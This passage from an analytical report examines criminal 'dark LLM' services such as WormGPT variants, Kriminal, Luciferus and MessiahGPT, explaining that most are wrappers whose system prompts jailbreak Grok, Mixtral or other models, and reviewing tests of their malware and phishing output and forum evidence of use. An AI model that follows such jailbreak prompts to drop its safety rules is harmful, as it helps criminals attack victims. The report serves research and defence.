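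The services did refuse to reveal their system prompts, as their sellers had instructed, so Simonovich had to jailbreak them to see the prompts. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes the results, which Cato published in June 2025. The February variant's output identified its underlying model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The other variant's system prompt instructed it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would. Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

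The evidence for Mixtral is probably stronger than the evidence for Grok. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, and a seller can instruct one to give a false name, but a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral in a hidden instruction unless the service runs on Mixtral. Cato's conclusion about Grok has since gained some support, because other researchers found Grok behind a different service a year later.

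Simonovich told The Record, in *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, that in both cases the sellers had written system prompts that pushed the models to break their rules, and that no software flaw was involved. He added that xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so it could look for such prompts and revoke the seller's access, although he expected sellers to keep trying to evade detection. Mistral AI has no such control over other people's copies of Mixtral.

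Buyers had little way of knowing any of this. The October seller described the product as a model for "cyber security and hacking issues" that also helped with defence, and disclaimed legal responsibility for anything users did. The February seller called the chatbot an "Uncensored Assistant" and otherwise described it in harmless terms. Both adverts were closer to the wording WormGPT's maker used in his last weeks running it than to his original wording.

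In late September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, saw sellers promoting a "WormGPT 4". It cost $50 a month, or $220 for "lifetime" access that included the source code. The original WormGPT had cost €550 for one year. SecurityWeek's *WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT* reports that the researchers got it to write ransomware and a ransom note, but that its developers would not say whether they had trained a model or were jailbreaking an existing one. The lifetime offer is therefore hard to value, because if WormGPT 4 is a wrapper, buyers lose access when the company behind the underlying model closes the account.

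Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team, nevertheless described WormGPT as a model purpose-built for attacks. The developers' silence doesn't support that description. "Purpose-built service" would be a safer description, since anyone can build a criminal service around someone else's general-purpose model.

Rapid7 also examined KawaiiGPT, a free service that appeared in July 2025. Its developers claimed more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week. Rapid7 found little evidence that it does more than an ordinary chatbot, and thinks it matters mainly because a free tool makes crime with AI look easy and low-risk to beginners. It also puts pressure on paid competitors to offer something that a free chatbot doesn't, and the easiest way to do that is to make more impressive claims about their model.

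### What sellers offered in 2026

**Kriminal** is the best-documented service of 2026. It operates on the open web under its own name, with a customer login and a pricing page. Its five plans range from free to $99 a month, and the cheapest paid plan costs $12.99 for about 200 messages. Its operators advertised it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown showed that this was false. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes how the company's researchers read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. The operators had left a list of their suppliers in it, with a note on what each one did. Grok handled all the main conversations. An intermediary company passed specialist tasks to two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, and another supplier did the web searches.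 When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it identified itself as Grok and output its system prompt, which tells the underlying model to disregard its safety rules.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the link to Grok, which two methods support, as much more certain than the link to Anthropic's Claude. The code lists Claude at 15 cents a message and Grok at 10, but the chatbot didn't confirm the use of Claude, and the code doesn't show how the operators got access to it.

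The two methods identified the same company but different models. The code lists versions of Grok 3, whereas the chatbot called itself Grok 4. Neither model was new, as Weidener and colleagues had already tested Grok 4.20 in May 2026, so ThreatDown's description of the service as cheap "frontier" AI for criminals seems generous.

Kriminal's home page claimed more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent. Both numbers come from the operators, who could have made them up. If the numbers are accurate, the average active user had sent about eight messages, which suggests that most people tried the chatbot and left.

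Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026), another security company's survey of criminal forums, found **MessiahGPT** on sale from $8 a month after 50 free questions. The operator makes the boldest technical claim, which is to have trained a new model from scratch, without any safety training, on unfiltered web pages, leaked documents and dark web archives. The operator also advertises a design with 128 "experts", meaning separate parts of the model, of which only 16 process any one piece of text.

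Trellix states that MessiahGPT is not a jailbroken commercial model, but undercuts this by adding that nobody can check the technical claims from outside. The price of $8 a month is another reason for doubt. The operator would need 125,000 monthly payments to recover each million dollars spent on training, before paying to run the model. WormGPT had about 200 customers, even with worldwide press coverage.

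The security company Sophos noticed an advert for **Luciferus** on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the seller promised a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a trained model. Sophos could not verify this and judged, with low confidence, that Luciferus actually runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

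"Low confidence" has its usual meaning among analysts here, a guess that they wouldn't be surprised to see overturned. But Sophos's general argument doesn't depend on Qwen. Training a new LLM takes a lot of expertise, data and computing power, so a claim to have done it needs more support than a statement in an advert. Luciferus is also inconsistent about its plans and prices. Its forum advert listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while its website listed plans with different names at about $22, $35 and $47.

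Luciferus did answer when Sophos asked its cheapest version for a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It returned source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test shows only that the service doesn't refuse such requests.

A leaked service gives the clearest view inside one of these businesses. On 1 December 2026, the Russian newspapers Vedomosti and Kommersant reported on a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) reports the experts' conclusion that buyers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), sellers were charging $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models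 that they passed off as special AI for cyberattacks.

The researchers had obtained the leaked source code of one such service, which the newspaper doesn't name. The service used an open-weight Mistral model that composed its answers from public articles about cybersecurity. A system prompt instructed the model to act as an AI without restrictions. The service could neither scan a network for weak points automatically nor produce viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, although the seller had advertised both.

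More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200, or roughly 5%, had paid. WormGPT's maker gave the same number of paying customers in 2023. The match is presumably a coincidence, and two services can't represent the whole market, but both numbers are tiny compared with the publicity that dark LLMs receive. The leaked figure is more trustworthy because it didn't come from a seller talking to a journalist.

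One leaked service can't show that all the others are fakes. Rapid7 calls many of the smaller brands "scam-of-the-month" services but thinks that some do provide models without refusals. Lin, Liao and colleagues found a similar mixture among the services of 2023.

### Three ways to build a dark LLM

A seller can rent a company's model and jailbreak it, run an open-weight model, or train a new one. The choice affects what the seller pays, how long the service lasts and who can stop it.

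| Construction | Seller's main cost | What can end the service | Who can shut it down | Evidence that it exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper on a hosted model | The supplier's charge for each request | A closed account, or an update that defeats the jailbreak | The model's developer, then the web host and payment company | Strong for Kriminal, good for the February 2025 WormGPT variant |
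| Open-weight model | Computing power | Loss of servers, or a seller who gives up | Whoever hosts the servers; nobody, if the buyer runs it at home | Strong for the leaked Mistral service, good for the Mixtral variant, weak for Luciferus |
| Newly trained model | Data, expertise and far more computing power | The same events as for an open-weight model | The same hosts | No confirmed case; MessiahGPT's claim is unverified |

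A **wrapper** costs almost nothing to start. Its operator needs a website, a way to take payment and a working system prompt, and pays for the model only when customers use it. Stolen access can reduce the cost further. Trellix found one buyer on a criminal forum offering 50 cents to $35 for each hijacked Claude login, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance remained. It also found a reseller advertising access to commercial models at 65% below the official price.

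A wrapper is also easy to interrupt. xAI could close Kriminal's account and stop its main function at once. But ThreatDown argues that services like this are resilient because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company sees a payment and the hosting company sees traffic, but neither sees what a customer asked for. ThreatDown therefore expects that shutting down such a service would take a dozen separate complaints to a dozen companies instead of one seizure. This is right about getting rid of Kriminal entirely, but it understates how much xAI can see, since xAI receives the requests themselves. The harder problem is that the operator can open another account, buy a stolen one or switch to another model, and customers might not notice.

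An **open-weight model** removes that dependence, but the seller has to pay for hardware. According to Scientific American, computing power was the main obstacle for anyone who wanted to use GPT-J. It still constrains some sellers. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* describes a darknet assistant that took three to five minutes over some tasks, which suggests that its operator was short of computing power. Hosting a model also takes more work than forwarding requests, and Positive Technologies estimates that open-weight models take 5 to 13 months to match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks.

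A service built on an open-weight model should last longer than one built on a jailbreak, as Markovic points out, because no developer's update can end it. But a seller who rents the model from a hosting company is almost as easy to cut off as one who rents Grok. Kriminal rented Llama and Mistral Large through an intermediary that could refuse its business. Who can intervene therefore depends more on where the model runs than on its licence.

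The extreme case is software that buyers run themselves. Trellix describes one such tool, APEX AI, which its seller offered for planning attacks. Buyers needed no account that a company could ban, and their copies would keep working if the seller disappeared. It is unknown whether the tool worked as advertised. A probable successor later appeared as an online service at $100 a month. If it was the successor, the seller gave up those advantages, perhaps because a subscription brings in money every month.

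A **newly trained model** would have the same independence but cost much more. It would also bring few benefits, since a criminal can download a capable model and remove its refusals. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the main public sharing site that their publishers labelled as free of guardrails, and it reports more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. SecureWorld's *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*, which summarises the same research, says genuinely custom-trained criminal models are rare. ReliaQuest separately reviewed criminal forums and found that most users want to get more out of existing models because this is cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own.

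These companies all sell security products, so they have reasons to make the market sound frightening. But their findings here make the dark LLM sellers look less formidable, which is some reason to believe the companies.

If its maker told the truth, the original WormGPT falls between the last two constructions, because he started with GPT-J and trained it further on malware, which is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Public descriptions often blur this distinction. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, for instance, separates uncensored models, criminal-designed models and jailbroken commercial models. A chatbot can fall into the second category through its name and advert alone, as the leaked Mistral service did, even though the category sounds technical.

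Sellers therefore depend more on other people's work than they admit in their adverts. The valuable part of a wrapper is its jailbreak, so publishing one that still works gives sellers the main thing they need, and publishing an uncensored model gives them most of a finished product. Criminals can also use what is published without paying a seller, which may be why so many sellers pretend to have something of their own.

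### Action against the sellers

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no arrest or prosecution of anyone for selling a dark LLM. A case may have gone unreported, or prosecutors may have charged a seller with another offence and barely mentioned the chatbot.

Police do pursue the markets where criminals trade. They have repeatedly taken down versions of BreachForums, and criminals have repeatedly revived it. The site carried adverts for both of Cato's WormGPT variants and for MessiahGPT. In October 2026, *Authorities charge alleged OLVX cybercrime marketplace operator in North Macedonia* (Kapko, 2026) reported charges against a 20-year-old accused of running a general cybercrime marketplace. Officials had disrupted the site and arrested the suspect in April, after it had reportedly made more than $500,000 in sales since 2023. If WormGPT's maker gave an honest customer count,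 his business was probably much smaller, so police might treat sellers like him as a low priority.

A prosecutor would also have to connect a seller to a crime. Last's first advert, which promised "illegal stuff", would presumably have helped more than an advert that offers a privacy-focused assistant and disclaims responsibility for its users. Sellers writing adverts now have several years of examples to copy.

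WormGPT closed because of publicity. The companies whose models the sellers use could do more, but they have said little. xAI and Mistral AI didn't answer reporters' questions about Cato's findings in June 2025. They may have closed the accounts involved without announcing it. If xAI did, this didn't keep other sellers away, since ThreatDown found 14 months later that Kriminal was running on Grok.

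## Do the services work, and do criminals use them?

A dark LLM that secretly runs on Grok could still be useful to a criminal, who cares mostly about whether it produces working code or a convincing letter. The best evidence on whether the services work comes from one team that bought a range of them in 2023 and tested them. Evidence on whether criminals use them is more indirect, because it comes mainly from posts on cybercrime forums.

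### Buying the services of 2023

Lin and colleagues, then at Indiana University, did the testing for *Malla*. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 12 October 2023. They searched with 145 phrases related to language models, used GPT-4 to sort the results and checked the remaining listings by hand. Only 25 listings offered an LLM for crime. These advertised 14 services, ten of which had appeared in July or August 2023, while WormGPT was in the news.

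The researchers asked each seller for a free sample and tried to buy the service if they didn't get one. They got two free samples and bought seven services. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing, and other buyers on the forums reported the same of WormGPT. DarkBERT's seller became alarmed when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

The tests therefore don't cover WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two services that made the market famous. The team tested the other services in September and October 2023. If they tried to buy WormGPT around then, they did so after its maker had announced that it was closing, and they may have paid through an abandoned website or an impostor's.

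They also tested 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate sites where people publish chatbots built on other companies' models. They included a chatbot if it gave at least one properly formed answer in three attempts at a malicious request. Of the 198, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, these chatbots had an average of 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots.

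The usage figure that Lin and colleagues find alarming counts every use, criminal or not. They selected candidates partly with a filter for "not safe for work" text, so many visitors may have come for sexual conversation. A chatbot that writes malware when a researcher asks may rarely get such a request from anyone else.

The nine services for sale also relied mostly on OpenAI's models:

| Service | Model behind it | Code that compiled | Emails that were readable and passed a spam filter | Status in March 2024 |
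| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% | Host site closed |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 13% | Model retired |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 57% | 27% | Model retired |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 52% | 67% | Model retired |
| CodeGPT | Not identified; used a jailbreak prompt | 29% | 0% | Working |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% | Host site closed |
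| FreedomGPT | An uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% | 13% | Working |
| MakerGPT | Not identified; used a jailbreak prompt | 11% | 0% | Working |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | Working |

The researchers inferred which models EscapeGPT, DarkGPT and FreedomGPT used by comparing each service's answers with those of six candidate models. Their method had a precision of 87% on examples where they knew the model, and its results agreed with what the services' websites and network traffic suggested.

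### How good was the output?

Lin and colleagues took their test requests from the sellers' adverts. This should have favoured the sellers, who presumably advertised what their products did well. Of the 31 requests, 21 asked for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for fake websites. The researchers put each request to every service three times.

The code had to compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program without finding errors. Only four services produced code that did so more than half the time. Price did not indicate quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did much worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

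Code that did compile usually escaped detection by VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Two security professionals reviewed 30 undetected samples and judged that 26 had a malicious function, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. But the team did not run the code on a protected computer, where antivirus software might have detected it by its behavior.

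The services did badly at a harder task, writing *exploits*, which are programs that take advantage of a specific flaw in software. Lin and colleagues installed a call-centre program with two known flaws. The services had written 50 exploits for those flaws, and the researchers tried 22 that had compiled. None of them worked. Five attempted the right kind of attack, but many of the others only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

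The researchers then tried these exploits, along with 17 written for a third flaw, on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program for teaching security. Seven of the 39 worked. The services could evidently reproduce a textbook attack but not adapt it to a real target, which is where a beginner would most need help.

To test the phishing material, the team recruited 83 American adults online and showed each of them nine emails and nine websites. Some came from the services, some were real phishing from before the release of GPT-3.5, and some were legitimate. Participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails and 69% of the older, human-written ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%.

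The services' emails seem to have been too pushy. About three-quarters of them urgently demanded account details or a similar action, whereas most of the older emails tried to get the reader to open an attachment or start a conversation. The services' fake websites looked plainer than the older ones, with less colour and fewer images.

Several features of the study limit what the gap shows. Participants also labelled nearly 40% of the genuine emails as phishing, so they were probably suspicious of every email. They saw no sender addresses or links, which often reveal real phishing. The older emails came from a security company's collection and may have been better than average. Still, the study provides no evidence that a criminal would have written worse phishing without the services.

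All these results are dated, because current models are far better than those the 2023 services used. Buyers of those services also had to run and repair the code themselves, whereas coding agents can now test and correct their own work. The failed exploits are therefore a poor guide to what a customer of a newer service such as Kriminal might get today. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about the study's age, and add that guardrails have improved since 2023.

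Lin and colleagues' comparison of the paid services with public jailbreaks is probably less out of date. They collected 96 jailbreak prompts that were public and still worked on GPT-3.5, and used them to request malicious code. The results generally resembled the paid services' code more closely than the services' code resembled each other's. In one case, a jailbreak's program and a paid service's program were identical apart from the comments. EscapeGPT's hidden instructions also appeared to resemble a jailbreak already posted on a public website.

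EscapeGPT's customers were probably paying for something they could have gotten for free, and the seller had probably taken the jailbreak from someone who published it.

### What WormGPT earned and how long the others lasted

Lin's team at Indiana never gained access to WormGPT, but they found two cryptocurrency addresses it used. They traced $28,325 in payments to those addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and called the revenue "staggering".

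It is hard to tell how many customers this represents. The Bitcoin address received 27 payments averaging about $990, while the Ethereum address received 57 averaging about $27. The researchers say they checked that the amounts fitted the sale prices, but neither average is close to the €109 a month they found advertised for WormGPT. Some of the large payments may have been for annual plans or private copies, but the small ones are harder to explain. The last payments came about a month after WormGPT closed, so some buyers may have paid and received nothing, as the researchers did.

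The total of $28,000 over two months is consistent with the maker's claim to have had about 200 customers, and he may also have used other addresses. But it is modest for the most famous criminal chatbot.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services the team had tested still worked, and the four that had written the most usable code had all stopped working. Three of those stopped because OpenAI retired the models they ran on in January 2024, apparently without intending to shut the services down. Lin and colleagues reported the 198 free chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023, and 150 were still available the following March.

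The team also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output. None of the malicious code from the services was already in VirusTotal's records, and none of the emails or websites closely matched real phishing from the period. This is weak evidence that criminals hadn't used the output. Even large-scale use could have gone unnoticed, because a model writes something different each time and the comparison included only 71 real phishing emails.

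### What people on the forums say about them

If dark LLMs were turning beginners into competent criminals, some of those beginners would probably mention it on cybercrime forums. Hughes and colleagues looked for such reports in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for words such as "LLM", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every matching thread that began in November 2022 or later. This gave them 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because "model" and "prompt" have other uses.

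There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers combined three samples. They took 300 threads at random from different forums and periods, and another 300 spread across the subjects a sorting program had found. The third sample was 2,603 threads that a language model had picked out as concerning *vibe coding*, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it. Two researchers analysed these 3,203 threads, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

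The combination was important because about a fifth of the threads the language model picked were irrelevant, and it nearly always put the rest in the wrong category. Its sample alone would also have suggested that vibe coding dominated the forums, but the random samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

Forum readers were very curious about what Hughes and colleagues call "Dark AI". Sellers advertised new services on most of the major forums until late 2024. Readers asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations to show that a chatbot was willing to discuss crime, usually in very general terms. Many reviewers did not find the services particularly useful. Some complained that the services couldn't produce usable code without an expert's help.

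The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these services to learn or to build working tools. They compare the enthusiasm to other ways newcomers act like hackers, such as installing an operating system that security testers use. People seem to have enjoyed the chatbots together without committing much crime with them. Grosse and Ebert similarly found that many ordinary British users tried to get past refusals for entertainment.

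Beginners also had better options, because low-level cybercrime already depends on ready-made scripts, templates and rented services. A newcomer who can copy a working tool gains little from a chatbot that writes a broken one. When one user posted a method for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that attackers like that would make a security analyst's job very easy. Many newcomers also come to the forums for company and a sense of belonging, which they don't expect from a chatbot.

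Discussion of dark LLMs declined from early 2024, and people talked more about jailbreaking mainstream models. Those who reported success with AI were mostly experienced programmers doing ordinary programming, often in legitimate jobs, with no obvious need for a jailbreak. AI also caught on in businesses that were already highly automated and earned very little per item, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even these businesses still needed a lot of human work. Some romance fraudsters complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of to them.

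### Do other studies agree?

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied fewer conversations but reached more exclusive forums. They worked with Flare Systems, a threat intelligence company that employs one of them, and used its search tool to find discussions from January to July 2025 about AI and its malicious uses. The tool returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163, containing messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. Some of these forums admit only people invited or vetted by existing members.

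Dupont and his co-authors also found growing curiosity about AI, alongside doubts about whether it worked, how it would affect people's businesses and whether it was safe to use. Hughes and colleagues consider these findings consistent with their own, since the discussions were mostly about using or jailbreaking mainstream models and showed very little successful adoption of dark LLMs. The agreement is useful because the two teams had different data. But Dupont's team searched specifically for talk of malicious AI, so their sample can't show how common such talk is.

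The more exclusive forums may be taking AI more seriously. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, a news report on the same research, several elite forums had added sections for AI, and some users offered, for an hourly fee, to help others set up models. Fraudsters discussed assistants that would suggest replies to call-centre staff during calls with victims. But contributors to malware threads stressed how much expertise it took to make generated code work. Dupont expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers.

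A third study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), measured how often AI comes up in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large forum on the anonymous Tor network. Among 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026, it found 1,102 (0.30%) that mentioned AI. A search for the names of WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar products returned 109 matches, or about three per 10,000 posts and comments.

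The hacking community produced 62% of the talk about AI. The bank fraud community mentioned it three times in all, and the money laundering community five times. AI came up in about 1% of posts and comments in the hacking community and less elsewhere, so it is strange that Sundriyal and colleagues write that it "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge.

The researchers also read the 109 matches as evidence that purpose-built criminal AI has a measurable presence. But a match only shows that someone mentioned a product, and a person who mentions WormGPT might be asking whether it is a scam. On the other hand, the researchers searched for only five product names, all from 2023 or similar to names from that year, so they would have missed newer services such as Kriminal. Fraudsters may also use a chatbot every day to write letters without posting about it.

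Some forum users prefer to make their own dark LLMs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of uncensored models by Lin and colleagues, found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. Experienced users were giving newcomers instructions, scripts and tools for building cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT. This may be one reason the paid services attract so few customers, and it means that criminals use uncensored models more than sales of those services indicate.

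The same study suggests that most paying customers don't want these services for crime. One erotic role-play service built on uncensored models reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. WormGPT and the leaked Mistral-based service reportedly had about 200 paying customers each. But these figures cover only three services, and erotic services aren't always harmless. The researchers found that some dealt in sexual material about children.

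### What changed in 2026

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summarises work by Hughes and his co-authors, one of whom is based there. The headline fits their data up to the end of 2025 fairly well, but not what they found afterwards.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and analysed 575 threads from the new period. From January, forum users adopted Claude for vibe coding on a large scale, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry did. They used it mostly for the general programming that any online business needs, legal or not, and much less for tasks specific to cybercrime.

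Expertise still mattered. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools, and many more complaints were about AI-written projects that had become impossible to maintain. Other users said they had finished a program with AI but couldn't find a way to make money from it. Prices for software work were falling, and some fraudsters wrote about taking low-paid manual jobs to top up their income. AI coding seems to have become so common that it gave nobody much of an advantage.

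Some forum users discussed using AI agents, mainly for dull administrative tasks and running fake accounts. Demand for mainstream AI also created a new opportunity for fraud within the forums, where more sellers were offering access to Claude that they didn't have.

But the evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier period. The language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads, and Hughes and colleagues had found that this method overstates the amount of vibe coding when used alone. They added random and keyword samples, but these contributed few new threads. The shift to AI coding is still probably real, because a separate count of product names found that mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, but its size is uncertain.

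Most criminals who took up AI in 2026 used the same product as everybody else, so none of this amounts to a revival of dark LLMs. Sellers of dark LLMs can still get business from people who want something that Claude refuses to do, but they are a smaller group than the criminals who want help with programming.

### Do guardrails slow criminals down?

Hughes and colleagues think companies' guardrails have made it harder for low-skilled criminals to use AI on a large scale. They rely partly on complaints that jailbreaks were hard to find and soon stopped working. They also take the existence of paid services for making sexual images as a sign that guardrails had kept some customers from making the images themselves. Jailbreaking was still a major concern in the 2026 data, and the methods had become more elaborate.

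The paper is critical of the AI industry throughout, so its authors have no obvious reason to flatter AI companies, and they admit that this conclusion may seem odd coming from them. They compare guardrails to police action against services that rent out attacks on websites. The constant disruption makes that business more expensive and keeps it from growing, even though new services replace the ones that close.

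The argument is reasonable, but the forum data can't show how much crime guardrails prevent, because nobody compared similar groups of criminals with and without them. A beginner who gives up on a jailbreak may go back to a ready-made script and commit the same crime. Some users also reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter guardrails than American models, so people may respond to one company's strict rules by switching to another. Guardrails also can't do much about requests that look innocent, as most of the criminals' programming requests seem to.

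The finding still counts against Pliny's view that guardrails achieve little. An expert jailbreaker is a poor judge of how much trouble guardrails give a beginner. Beginners depend on methods that other people post, so publishing a jailbreak that works removes the obstacle for everyone until the company responds.

The same threads also give the jailbreakers' case some support, though, because beginners got little out of unrestricted chatbots even when they had access to one. If that is still true, a published jailbreak may remove a real obstacle but add little crime. That could change as models improve, because a chatbot that never refuses is more dangerous if its code works.

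### What forum talk cannot show

Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, so their results don't cover closed groups, large criminal organisations or people who only talk in private. The researchers think these communities may have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube. Their data also end in July 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that autumn.

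Some sellers don't need cybercrime forums to reach customers. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a service whose developer publishes instructions on a public code-sharing site and posts tutorials on YouTube. The developer says the service is for ethical hacking and security research. Buyers can make contact through Discord, Telegram or email, so a customer who found the service on YouTube might never post on a cybercrime forum.

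People who succeed may also keep quiet, because describing a profitable method could help competitors and the police. Hughes and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains their results. Forum users gain status by demonstrating new skills, and when a method works, somebody usually starts selling tools, guides or support for it. The researchers found no such market for serious malware built around LLMs. Where AI did help, such as with spam websites and fake accounts, people discussed their methods at length.

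This argument is strong for criminals who use open forums but weaker for skilled groups that write their own tools and don't want to sell them. Dupont and his co-authors found plenty of doubt even on invitation-only forums, but their data end in July 2025, before the spread of AI coding that Hughes and colleagues observed.

Security companies have been somewhat less dismissive of the services. Sophos first studied the forums in November 2023. A year later, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* found that many criminals were still sceptical but that attitudes had shifted slightly. Rapid7 concludes that criminal AI saves time and reduces the skill an attacker needs. SecurityWeek likewise reported that tools such as WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT make attacks easier for less-skilled people.

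These claims don't directly contradict the forum research, because a tool can make an attack easier even if few people use it. Palo Alto Networks got WormGPT 4 to write ransomware, which showed what a security researcher could get from the service. It would take evidence from actual attacks to show that a beginner had gotten the same thing, made it work and used it on somebody.

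## How far can threat-intelligence reports on this market be trusted?

Most of what the public knows about dark LLMs comes from *threat intelligence*, research on attackers and their markets done mostly by security companies, AI developers and government agencies. The reports are fairly reliable about what sellers offer, and increasingly reliable about which models the services run on. They are much less reliable about how many people use the services and whether anyone gets hurt, and those questions matter more for the jailbreakers' defence.

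### How researchers gather the evidence

The easiest method is to read adverts. An advert proves that somebody offered something at a certain price on a certain day. For Sophos' *AI in the underground*, researchers collected posts from spring 2026 about "AI-enabled" criminal tools, and said they hadn't validated the claims. In one post, a forum administrator described a program for disguising malware. Someone else had used almost the same words on X a day earlier, with a link to public code. Anyone who read only the forum could have mistaken the program for a new criminal product.

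Researchers also pose as buyers. In summer 2023 SlashNext, the company that had tested WormGPT, approached the seller of FraudGPT, who went by "CanadianKingpin12". According to Enterprise Security Tech, SlashNext wanted to know whether FraudGPT was better than WormGPT, and the seller strongly emphasised that it was. These conversations can reveal plans and demonstrations that sellers don't post publicly, but what sellers say in private is no more reliable than their public advertising. Somebody has to pay to find out whether the product exists. Lin's team paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT, which never arrived.

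A researcher with access to a service can try to make it reveal its base model, as Cato did with two WormGPT variants, or look for technical traces of its suppliers. This evidence is better because it often contradicts the seller. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* (Trend Micro, January 2026), Ciancaglini and Sancho examined Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month and supposedly runs an uncensored model on its own infrastructure. They concluded that it actually passes requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) examined the website code and network records of four services, including Xanthorox, and repeatedly found the same legitimate suppliers. These methods can show who supplies a service, but not how many customers it has or what they do with the answers.

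Counting forum mentions gives only a rough measure of attention. Dupont and colleagues discarded almost 99% of the threads their search returned. Some of the discarded threads listed free AI tools, and others promoted AI for cryptocurrency trading and looked like attempts to cheat fellow criminals. Dupont and colleagues also warn that an unknown number of posts come from undercover analysts, who must join conversations to keep their access, so a company's count may include posts written by its competitors' staff.

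AI developers have the most direct evidence of actual crimes because they can examine the accounts they ban. Their conversation logs can show what a criminal asked for and received, which no forum post can. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* describes an August 2025 report in which Anthropic presented ten cases of people using Claude with criminal intent. But Anthropic chose the ten cases, and they cover only Claude. As Hughes and colleagues point out, developers generally don't publish the underlying data, so outsiders can't work out how common such cases are or how often the attempts failed.

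Researchers disagree about how far to trust these disclosures. Dupont and his co-authors praise Anthropic's later account of a Chinese state-sponsored spying operation as thorough, partly because it reported that Claude's false answers had hampered the attackers. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that the failure rate was high and that the efficiency gains probably made little difference.

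### The steps from an advert to a victim

A service can fail to cause harm at several points after someone advertises it. Each claim about it needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody offered the service | A saved copy of the advert | Nearly every report on this market |
| Somebody bought it | Payment records or the seller's customer database | Cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT |
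| The buyer received it | A test purchase, or accounts from several independent buyers | The purchases by Lin's team |
| It works | A test of its output on a realistic target | The same team's failed exploits |
| It harmed somebody | Evidence from an attack that links it to the service | The same team looked and found none |

Sellers on these markets often cheat their customers, so a sale doesn't prove delivery. Even a working tool doesn't guarantee a victim, because a fraudster with a persuasive letter about new bank details still needs a firm to send it to, an employee who believes it and an account that can receive the money.

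Most reports stop at the first row. Some add a screenshot or a demonstration video, but these also come from the seller. For *Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 Trend Micro study, Sancho and Ciancaglini looked for proof that FraudGPT worked and found only promotional material and the seller's videos.

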